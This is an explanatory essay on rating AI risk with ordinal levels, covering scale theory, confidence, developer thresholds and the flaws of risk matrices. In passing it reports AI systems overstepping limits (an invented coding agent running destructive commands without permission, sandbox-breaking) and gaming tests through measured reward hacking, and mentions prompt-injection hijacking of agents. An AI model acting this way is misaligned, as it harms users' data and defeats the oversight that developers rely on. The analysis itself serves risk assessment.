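# Rating AI risk on ordinal scales: levels, reasons, confidence and missing information

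## What an ordinal risk rating contains

An ordinal risk rating assigns a risk to one of a few ordered levels, such as low, moderate or high. Credit agencies use such levels to grade borrowers, and emergency-room nurses use them to sort patients by urgency. AI developers, researchers and campaign groups now publish similar ratings about AI. Some cover the danger a new model poses, while others cover how carefully a company manages such dangers or how much harm an accident caused. A scorecard is a published table of ratings made by a stated method, and the rater is the person, panel or AI model that assigns the level.

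The example below concerns a software company's AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little human supervision. The company, the agent and all the figures are invented.

> The risk that the coding agent destroys customer data within twelve months is moderate. Confidence in this level is low. In 400 test tasks the agent ran a destructive command without permission six times. An engineer reviews every change to the main database, but nobody reviews changes to the backups. The raters had no logs from the two teams that already give the agent full access.

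The rating has five components. The first is the risk being rated, which is one kind of harm from one agent over twelve months. The level might be different over five years, or for leaked passwords instead of lost data. The raters accounted for the engineer's reviews when choosing a level, so they rated the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards.

The next component is the level, "moderate". The word means little until the company supplies an anchor, which is a written description, number or example that fixes what "moderate" covers. Confidence is how well the evidence supports the level, and the company states it separately. The reasons are the test result and the facts about who reviews what. Stating them lets an outsider object, for instance, that 400 test tasks may look nothing like a working day. The last component is the missing information, meaning evidence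 that bears on the rating but that the raters did not have. Here that is the logs, which could raise or lower the level, so the company now knows to collect them.

Developers' own risk reports contain much the same components at far greater length. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) takes up more than sixty pages. It has a threat model, definitions, eight claims supporting the rating, four limitations and an overall assessment.

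### Four kinds of scale

The word "ordinal" comes from a theory of measurement. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and did not reach agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that measuring means assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce different scales. He classified the scales by how freely one can renumber the things without losing information. A summary such as an average makes sense only if such renumbering doesn't change its meaning.

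| Scale | What the rater can establish | Renumbering that loses nothing | Summaries that make sense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things belong to the same class | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Counts, the most common class | Type of harm: financial, physical |
| Ordinal | Also which of two things is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Also the median and percentiles | Low, moderate, high |
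| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Also the mean and standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | x′ = ax, with a positive | Also the standard deviation as a share of the mean | Number of files deleted |

On an ordinal scale, the levels "low, moderate, high" can be numbered 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 10. Suppose a company rates three risks from each of two agents, and agent A gets low, low and high while agent B gets low, moderate and moderate. With the numbers 1, 2, 3, both agents average 1.67. With 1, 2, 10, agent A looks much worse, at 4 against 1.67. With 1, 5, 6, agent B looks worse, at 3.67 against 2.67. All three numberings preserve the order, and we have no basis in the level names for choosing one. The median is "low" for A and "moderate" for B under any such numbering. But it ignores A's one high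 risk, so a summary that Stevens's rules allow can still be a poor guide to danger.

The same gap appears if the levels stand for probabilities. Suppose the invented company defines "low" as a chance below 0.1% a year, "moderate" as 0.1% to 5%, and "high" as anything above 5%. One "moderate" risk can then be fifty times as likely as another, and a "moderate" risk of 4.9% is far closer to a "high" risk of 5.1% than to a "moderate" risk of 0.2%.

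Converting measured failure rates to ordinal levels discards the distances between them. The AI safety startup Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did it 4.1% of the time, about five times as often. If Gray Swan had published only "very low" and "low", readers could not have worked out that ratio. The ratio compares failures in 25 test scenarios and does not measure harm in the world.

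Stevens conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results from averaging ordinal data, and he saw little use in outlawing the practice. He warned that the average goes wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and reject scale type as a rule for choosing statistics. They retell Frederic Lord's story about a professor accused of selling freshmen unusually low football jersey numbers. Jersey numbers are only labels, but a statistician can sensibly average them to test the charge, so whether a calculation makes sense depends on the question being asked.

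That is a good argument, but it works less well for risk levels than for jersey numbers. The freshmen were complaining about the numbers themselves, whereas a reader of a risk scorecard cares about the danger the numbers represent. Anyone who averages risk levels should therefore give some defence of the spacing they assume between levels.

### Level, confidence and forecast

Two people at a frozen pond both rate the risk of falling through as low. One has drilled ten holes and measured thick ice in each. The other has just arrived and sees some children skating. They give the same level, but the person who drilled has more confidence in it. If the ice creaks, the newcomer has good reason to change the rating, while the person who drilled may reasonably keep theirs. Someone who had drilled and found thin ice would combine a high level with high confidence. "Low risk" and "low confidence"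 therefore mean different things, though a hurried reader can easily confuse them.

A rating also differs from a probability forecast. "There is a 4% chance that the agent destroys customer data by 31 December" concerns one event and one date, and on 1 January the company knows whether it happened. One outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was accurate, because events with a 4% chance do occur. But after several hundred such forecasts, an observer can check whether about 4 in 100 of the events happened, or score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

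An observer can't check a rating of "low" on its own. The rater seems to have been right if the data survive, and can reply that low never meant zero if the agent destroys them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi raised a similar complaint about the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Thezvi tentatively accepts "low" for misalignment risk and agrees that the model falls short of the next threshold for biological weapons, but asks what higher test result would have crossed that threshold.

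A level also differs from a forecast because it often combines the probability and severity of harm in one word, so "moderate" might describe a frequent nuisance or an unlikely disaster. A forecast gives the probability of one specified event. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by probability and severity together.

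### What AI scorecards rate

AI scorecards rate three different objects, and the similar-looking ladders make them easy to confuse.

An ordinal rating can describe the risk from a system. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic rated its newest model's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

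An ordinal rating can also describe the quality of a developer's safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers grade nine companies from A to F on areas such as risk assessment and governance.

Scorecards also rate the severity of incidents. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has used a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") and now covers 13 categories of harm. A severity score describes harm that has already happened, so it does not include a judgement of likelihood. A near miss may score 1 even if it reveals a serious risk for next year.

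An AI system can still pose a high risk when its developer gets a good grade for practice, because the danger also depends on what the system can do, who uses it and what it can reach. Similarly, a bomb-disposal team that follows excellent procedures still does more dangerous work than a careless office. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic received the highest overall grade of nine companies and led five of the six domains, but no company scored above C- on existential safety, the domain that concerns the most extreme dangers. Less than two months after the index appeared, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's own rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

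Readers can also mistake a poor grade for a sign of high risk. A company that publishes no safety framework will get a poor grade, and deserves one, but its model may still pose little danger if it is weak and few people use it.

### Why use levels, and why not numbers

The best reason to rate AI risk in levels is that data are scarce. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without a stable scientific consensus, where most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems. There are also no frequency data for catastrophes that have never happened. Yet a rater can often justify ranking one risk above another without putting a number on either. For example, a coding agent that can delete the backups is riskier than the same agent without that access, all else equal.

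Levels are also quick to assign. Too many incident reports now arrive for people to classify by hand, so the MIT team uses language models to do it. But MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the models' scores can bunch in a narrow band of the scale. Levels also make risks easier to compare, which is useful since a manager with forty risks and a small budget mainly needs to know where to start.

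Levels connect easily to decisions, because many decisions are choices between a few options, such as releasing a model or holding it back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1, the level for systems that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and pairs that judgement with extra biological safeguards. A company can easily write a rule in advance that ties a level to an action, and outsiders can easily hold the company to it.

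That link to decisions also gives teams a motive to understate risks. Murphy and Matthews (2026) point out in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that a higher level can delay a launch or force a team to pay for more controls. Optimism and anchoring (relying too heavily on the first estimate heard) also lower ratings or add noise to them. Murphy and Matthews would replace the question "how likely is this?" with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias.

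Critics of levels would rather have raters state probabilities, and their strongest argument is that levels can't be used in calculations. If the invented coding agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying data worth $5 million, the expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000,000, or $100,000 a year, so a backup system that removes the whole risk for $30,000 a year is worth buying. Multiplying "moderate" by "serious" gives no dollar figure to compare with the backup system's price. Levels can't be added up either. If the company runs ten such agents and they fail independently, the chance that at least one destroys data within the year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That is well within the company's range for "high", but managers who see only ten ratings of "moderate" cannot calculate it.

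Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, make a related objection to broad legal categories. They argue that the EU AI Act sorts applications into classes such as "high risk" without allowing finer distinctions, and that fixed scores give a misleading sense of stability. Their alternative draws on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. It multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for context and runs simulations to estimate how much the score might vary. The quality of the output depends on the inputs, however exact it looks. A database of reported failures doesn't record how often the same systems worked, so it cannot by itself provide a probability of failure.

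A common worry about numerical probabilities is that "2.3%" sounds like a measurement even when it is a guess. Giving a range, such as 1% to 4%, addresses much of this worry. Bias is a weaker argument for either format, since anchoring distorts probabilities as readily as levels. But probabilities can later be compared with how often the events happened, which can reveal the bias. This is a large advantage for a coding agent that handles thousands of tasks a week, but it nearly disappears for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The only remaining reason to use a number in that case is that it can be used in calculations.

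Raters can give both a level and a percentage. The invented company could publish "moderate" with "probably 1% to 4% a year" beside it. If its raters can defend only an ordering of the risks, they can say so and leave the percentage out.

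## Defining the risk and writing the levels

Before anyone picks a level, the company has to write down what the rating covers and what each level means. Ziosi and colleagues place this work in the planning stage of risk management, before any analysis. The order matters because a company that writes its levels after seeing the test results can set the boundaries to make those results look as good as possible.

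The invented company with the coding agent now wants to rate the risk that the agent causes outsiders at least $10 million of damage within 12 months, which is a wider risk than losing customer data. Its levels are very low (under 0.1%), low (0.1 to 1%), moderate (1 to 10%) and high (over 10%). These figures are also invented.

### What the rating covers

The company first defines the harmful event. It takes "outsiders" to mean anyone it doesn't employ, rather than only customers, and "damage" to include lost income as well as repair bills. It also adds up smaller incidents, so a hundred leaks that each cost outsiders $100,000 would reach $10 million. Another team could reasonably count only single large incidents, and would then get a lower probability for what sounds like the same risk.

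The minimum size of a severe or catastrophic harm varies widely between definitions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers thousands of deaths or billions of dollars as one possible definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that killed nobody and cost $20 billion would meet METR's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "catastrophic risk" its "plain meaning", with existential threats as an example but no figure, so readers could disagree about whether the same attack counts.

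A high minimum focuses raters on the worst harms but leaves them few or no past cases to consult. Ordinary software failures have often cost more than $10 million, so the invented company's raters have at least some past cases to consult.

The definition also covers the cause of the harm. OpenAI separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model acting on its own, because they need different safeguards. The invented company counts both, plus ordinary mistakes by the agent and attacks in which an outsider hijacks the agent by planting instructions in a web page. A team that considered only the agent's intended use would miss most of these causes. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

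The period alone can change the level. If the chance of harm stays at 0.9% a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.991⁵, or about 4.4%. The invented company would call the one-year risk low and the five-year risk moderate. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has a likelihood table with percentages but no period, so one team could rate a year of use and another the system's whole lifetime. The company also needs a rule for delayed harm, such as damage from a flaw that the agent writes in November and a thief exploits in March. It counts damage by the date it occurs.

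Raters must also decide whether to count safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to publish scores for each model before and after safeguards, using the same tests on different versions of the model. The score before safeguards was meant to guide security, which makes sense because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. At the invented company, a few tired engineers review the agent's work. The chance of harm is 12% without their review and 2% with it, so the risk is high without the safeguard and moderate with it. A reader who sees only "moderate" can't tell how much the rating depends on that review.

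The last choice is whether to rate the whole risk or only the part that AI adds. Suppose human engineers doing the same work would have a 1.5% chance of causing $10 million of damage, against 2% with the agent. The whole risk is moderate, but the agent adds only half a percentage point, which would be rated low. A customer deciding whether to trust the company with data needs to know the whole risk, while a manager deciding whether to switch off the agent needs to know how much risk it adds.

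To rate what a model adds, a rater has to choose a baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives to the help available from the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Without a fixed year, every developer could compare its new model with its rivals' latest ones, and each release could seem to add very little while the total kept growing. But a fixed year becomes harder to test against over time, since researchers running a trial in 2026 cannot easily give volunteers the internet of 2021.

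Both policies also take rivals into account. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that it announces the change and that it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic previously promised to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever others did. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Even if this argument is sound as policy, a rating of one company's contribution to risk does not measure how dangerous the whole industry is.

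### How many levels, and what follows from each

A company needs roughly as many levels as it has different responses. In 2023 OpenAI had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. In 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in the work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as something that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development too.

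Cutting the levels to two removed distinctions that changed nothing inside OpenAI, but outsiders can no longer tell from the level alone whether a model is far below High or just below it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated another, Astra, as Critical on 1 September. Someone following only the levels would have seen no change until February, and then both levels reached in about seven months.

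The invented company keeps four levels because it has four responses.

| Level | Chance of at least $10 million of damage to outsiders in 12 months | Expected cases among 1,000 such companies | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | Rate the agent again in a year |
| Low | 0.1% to just under 1% | 1 to just under 10 | Rate the agent again every quarter |
| Moderate | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | An engineer approves every change to customers' systems |
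| High | Over 10% | More than 100 | The agent loses access to customers' systems |

Each boundary is ten times the previous one, which suits a risk that might plausibly be one in 5,000 or one in 20. The table also puts exactly 1% in only one level, whereas the ranges "0.1 to 1%" and "1 to 10%" both include it.

These bands, like the company's earlier ones, hide large differences. Engineers could cut the risk from 9% to 1.1% and the level would stay at moderate. More levels would show more of such a change, but they help only if raters can tell them apart. For example, a boundary at 3% doesn't help a team that can't distinguish 2% from 4%.

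Tying actions to residual risk can also lead the company to remove safeguards it still needs. Suppose the agent is rated moderate, engineers start approving its changes, and the risk falls to low. If the company follows its table literally, it then drops the approvals and the risk goes back up. The company therefore keeps each safeguard for as long as the risk without it would be moderate or higher.

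### Anchors that two strangers could apply

A good test of an anchor is whether two strangers with the same evidence would choose the same level. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels meet this test only partly. In the table below, an exploit is a working method of attack, a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and a hardened target has strong defences.

| Level | 2023 | 2025 |
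|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | Dropped |
| Medium | Makes attackers more productive on key tasks, for example by more than halving the time | Dropped |
| High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Develops them "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same alternative as in 2023 |

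The strangers would find the old "medium" easier to apply than "many" and "critical systems", because they could time attackers with and without the model. OpenAI found in tests that Astra could use previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. A sceptic could accept this and still question whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. The strangers would probably agree that Astra is at least High but could disagree about whether it is Critical.

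Even a clear anchor can set a level too high or too low. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the 2023 levels because a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. OpenAI itself expected its risk categories to interact. A model very good at both persuasion and hacking, for example, might be more dangerous than either score suggests.

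Anthropic's system cards use the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic does not define "significantly" with a number. If a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one rater could call the help significant because the chance tripled, while another could disagree because it rose by only two percentage points.

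The threshold for novel weapons is easier to apply. It covers AI that can replace the scarce experts now needed to develop such weapons. Anthropic specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred of these experts, and has in mind harm at least comparable to COVID-19. Two independent raters would therefore be judging the same team and the same scale of harm. They could still disagree about whether the model can replace the experts, since nobody can fully test this.

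Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI write their own risk tiers, which they must define in measurable terms. If a company writes its tiers well, independent raters could apply them the same way, but they could not assume that another company's second tier means the same thing. Choosing which risks to rate also takes judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" as systemic, and companies can disagree about what was foreseeable.

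The UK's National Risk Register scores likelihood and impact in numbered bands, and the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* uses the same type of scale for government AI projects. The toolkit's five likelihood levels are "rare" (under 5%), "unlikely" (5% to 20%), "possible" (20% to 50%), "likely" (50% to 80%) and "almost certain" (over 80%). Two raters who both estimate 12% will choose "unlikely", but an estimate of exactly 20% or 50% fits two levels, and people who estimate by judgement tend to pick round numbers like these. The descriptions also overlap, since "unlikely" events are described as "unlikely but possible" and the next level up is called "possible".

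The bottom band is too wide for rating disasters. A 4% risk and a 0.004% risk both count as "rare", although the first is a thousand times more likely. The band would also include everything the invented company calls very low or low, and part of its moderate band. This matters less for the budget overruns and service failures that government teams mostly worry about. The toolkit warns that historical data on AI are lacking, and tells teams to combine the data they have with tests, expert judgement and trials. So the strangers are more likely to disagree about the percentage than about which band a given percentage belongs in.

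The Australian government's *Risk consequence guidance table* has five levels, from "insignificant" to "severe", for eight kinds of harm from government AI. Most of the level descriptions rely on adjectives. For example, a "moderate" privacy failure is a "breach of moderate amounts of sensitive data", which only repeats the name of the level. Higher levels involve "a large segment of the population" or "a vast number of individuals", without figures. Two people separately rating a leak of 50,000 records could easily differ by a level or more.

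The Australian levels also mix several quantities. The description of "severe" discrimination covers the harm itself, public outrage and the reforms needed afterwards. These often rise together, but an algorithm could wrongly deny benefits to thousands of people for years without anyone noticing, causing severe harm but no outrage. In the privacy row, the top level includes a "significant potential" to expose data, which adds likelihood to a scale of consequences. At the severe level for reputation, a minister expresses loss of confidence in the agency. This is very easy to check, but it depends on politics, since a minister might stay loyal through a disaster or lose patience over a trivial embarrassment.

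The table's examples are meant to illustrate the levels, and they work well enough for starting a conversation. Users would need a rule for conflicts to rate consistently, such as choosing the level by the number of people harmed and recording public reaction separately.

### Capability levels or risk levels

OpenAI's current levels describe what a model can do, while the invented company's levels describe how likely harm is after accounting for attackers, users and safeguards. Developers and risk specialists disagree about which kind of level should guide decisions.

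Capability levels are easier to test because a developer can check whether a model finds software flaws before anyone has misused it, without guessing how many criminals will try. Capability also doesn't fall when the developer adds a monitor or an approval step, so a safeguard doesn't lower the rating that justified it. The tests can still mislead. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find tools and prompts that get more out of the same model.

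The argument for rating risk rather than capability is that people care about harm, and capability is only one factor in it. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical but decided to release it because it judged that safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. This is consistent, but a member of the public who sees "Critical" learns little about the danger they face. They need a rating of the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and OpenAI gives only a verdict that the safeguards are sufficient. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging practices for advanced AI are often out of line with established risk management, in which likelihood and severity are central.

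Capability levels also leave out how people use a system. Anthropic partly corrects for this in its threshold for misaligned AI, which applies to systems that are heavily relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold in an AI company but not in a school.

A developer can try to work back from a tolerable risk to a capability. Suppose the invented company will accept a 1% chance of harm per year. Outsiders try to hijack its agent 200 times a year, each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, and any success does $10 million of damage. Then 1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰ must be at most 0.01, so q can be at most about 0.00005, or one success in 20,000 attempts.

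This calculation gives the engineers a clear target, but 400 test tasks are too few to confirm that they have met it, and the 200 attempts it assumes is a guess. If attackers make 2,000 attempts, the target becomes ten times stricter. The calculation is still useful because the company has to write down assumptions that a capability threshold alone would leave unstated. The sensible approach is to use capability levels to decide when precautions start, and to publish a separate level for the risk that remains after them.

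### Words or numbers

The other dispute is whether thresholds should be qualitative or numerical. Numerical thresholds are harder for a developer to change quietly. Numbers also show the size of a change. When Anthropic moved its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", the labels didn't show how large the change was.

Developers reply that they don't know enough to choose good numbers. OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds speculative. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the system is safe. It concedes that, with this flexibility, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments, but at present each developer largely judges its own.

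A numerical threshold can also depend on considerable judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, and one way to meet it is to double the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means achieving that 81-fold gain in one year. But the threshold also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the speed-up, and two people who agree that the gain was 81-fold could still disagree about how much of it automation caused.

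OpenAI instead sets its Critical level of self-improvement at a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both companies use numbers, but readers can't compare a doubling with a fivefold speed-up on a single scale without further work, because the baselines differ.

The weakest numbers are those that outsiders can't reproduce. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values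 are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The model with the lower perplexity might therefore not be the more capable one. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

A level defined in words can be checkable. For example, two engineers reading the same log would rarely disagree about whether "the agent deletes a backup without asking" applies. Numerical bands suit harms that raters can count or estimate from similar cases. For other harms, a description of an observable act is better than an adjective.

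### When the definitions change

Raters have good reasons to rewrite their levels when tests improve or new dangers appear, but keeping the same names for the rewritten levels causes problems. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI replaced "across all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems" in its definition of Critical. The new wording is more practical, since nobody can test a model on all software, but it is also easier to meet. A rater using the old wording could have declined to call Astra Critical on that condition, although the alternative condition, about novel attacks, did not change.

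The biological and chemical levels moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, and Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known one. The 2025 definitions drop both conditions. High now covers help for beginners with known threats, and Critical requires either a highly dangerous novel threat or full automation of the work. On the wording alone, a model that helped experts develop a fairly weak new weapon would have been High in 2023 but could fall below High today.

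More changes are likely. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

The invented company has the same problem. Its old scale for the risk of lost customer data defined "moderate" as 0.1% to 5% and "high" as anything above 5%. A 7% risk was high on that scale but is moderate on the new one, and a 0.5% risk has dropped from moderate to low. A manager comparing this year's scorecard with last year's could credit the engineers with reducing the risk when only the boundaries had changed. The company can prevent this by numbering each version of the scale, keeping the old definitions available and, in the year of a change, rating the agent on both versions.

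## Combining several scores into one

The invented company is choosing between its current coding agent and a rival product. Its raters score each agent from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous) on four components: how much the agent can reach, how often it makes serious errors in tests, how easily engineers would miss an error, and how hard the damage would be to undo. The current agent gets 5, 2, 2 and 1, and the rival gets 3 on everything. Which agent rates as riskier depends on how the raters combine the scores.

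| Method | Current agent | Rival agent | Riskier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (5 + 2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 3 | Rival |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on reach | 5 × 1/2 + (2 + 2 + 1) × 1/6 = 3.33 | 3 | Current |
| Product | 5 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 20 | 81 | Rival |
| Worst component | 5 | 3 | Current |

An average lets good scores make up for bad ones, so the current agent's good backups offset its wide access. This offset makes little sense if the agent can delete the backups.

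A weighted sum lets the raters count some components more than others, but they have to choose the weights. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post on the work of the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, warns that both the scores and the weights can be highly subjective. In this case, the current agent is rated riskier if reach carries more than 40% of the weight.

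A 5 on these scales doesn't mean five times as much danger as a 1, so multiplying scores doesn't make sense the way multiplying a probability by a loss in dollars does.

Using the worst component's score as the overall rating suits harms that need only one failure. But engineers could improve the other three components without changing the rating. A single mistaken score can also set the rating, and this becomes more likely as the number of components grows.

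### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine only two scores, likelihood and severity, in a grid called a risk matrix. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel on how the oil industry uses these grids. A company divides likelihood and severity into bands, usually five of each, which gives 25 cells. It colours each cell green (acceptable), yellow ("monitor, reduce if possible") or red (the company must reduce the risk). It then lists the harmful events, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, places each event in its cell and ranks them. Companies commonly rank events by numbering the bands from 1 to 5 and multiplying each event's two numbers.

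This score is used in place of the expected loss, which is the true product of likelihood and severity, and it can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst loss the company could suffer, and both scales have five equal bands. A risk with likelihood 0.39 and severity 0.39 falls in the second band on both scales, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. A risk with likelihood 0.05 and severity 0.81 falls in the first and fifth bands, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5 and ranks higher. But the true products are 0.152 and 0.041, so the expected loss is almost four times as large for the risk with the lower score.

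Replacing the multiplication with another formula would not solve this. Risks in the cell for likelihood 1 and severity 5 can have true products from 0 to 0.2, while those in the cell for 2 and 2 can have products from 0.04 to 0.16. Because these ranges overlap, any rule that gives each cell a single score will misrank some pairs or leave them tied. Moving the boundary at 0.4 down to 0.38 on both scales would give the first risk a score of 3 × 3 = 9 and correct this ranking, but it would cause errors in the ranking of other pairs.

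In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One cause is "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating. The figure is for random pairs, so a company whose risks differ enormously in size should do better.

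Cox also showed that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier harms tend to be milder. This is quite common, as Eight to Late (2009) points out, because many organisations face a mix of frequent nuisances and rare disasters. For example, suppose the likelihood and severity of each risk add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix counts anything above 0.5 as high. A risk with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.40 gets two lows, and its product is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.70 and severity 0.05 gets a high and a low, so it ranks above the first, although its product is only 0.035. In this set, every risk with a high has a smaller product than every risk with two lows. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

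Cox's other two objections are that the colours don't show where to spend money first, and that raters can classify uncertain harm differently. Suppose a red risk has an expected loss of $300,000, and the company can halve it for $250,000. Two yellow risks have expected losses of $100,000 each, and the company can remove each of them for $20,000. Halving the red risk saves $150,000 at a cost of $250,000, while removing both yellow risks saves $200,000 at a cost of $40,000. For uncertain harm, suppose a leak might cost nothing or $50 million. One rater may classify it by its average cost and another by its worst case.

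Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published scientific studies showing that risk matrices improve decisions about risk and, according to JPT, found none. They then reviewed 30 papers that recommended matrices and demonstrated their use. Most coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. An open-ended top severity band is another weakness. If it covers every loss above $20 million, a loss just over that amount gets the same score as a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's Macondo oil-well blowout. An AI scorecard with an open-ended "catastrophic" band would have the same problem.

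Their review also found that the direction of the numbering can change the ranking. Most of the 30 papers gave the worst band the highest number, but five gave it the lowest. Suppose one risk is in band 2 for likelihood and band 4 for severity, and another is in band 3 for both. If 5 is the worst band, multiplying the numbers gives scores of 8 and 9, so the second risk ranks as more dangerous. If 1 is the worst band, the first risk's numbers become 4 and 2, while the second's stay the same. The scores are still 8 and 9, but a lower score now means more danger, so the first risk ranks as more dangerous. The researchers also found that small changes to the width of the bands could reorder the risks.

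When Bratvold criticised risk matrices before an industry audience, some listeners defended them as good communication tools despite their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold answered that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation", though he saw no need for elaborate computer simulations either. *The Matrix Reloaded*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, says matrices promote discussion and a common understanding of the risks, but warns that people can use one to uphold a decision they have already made. Cox himself recommended caution and careful explanation rather than a ban.

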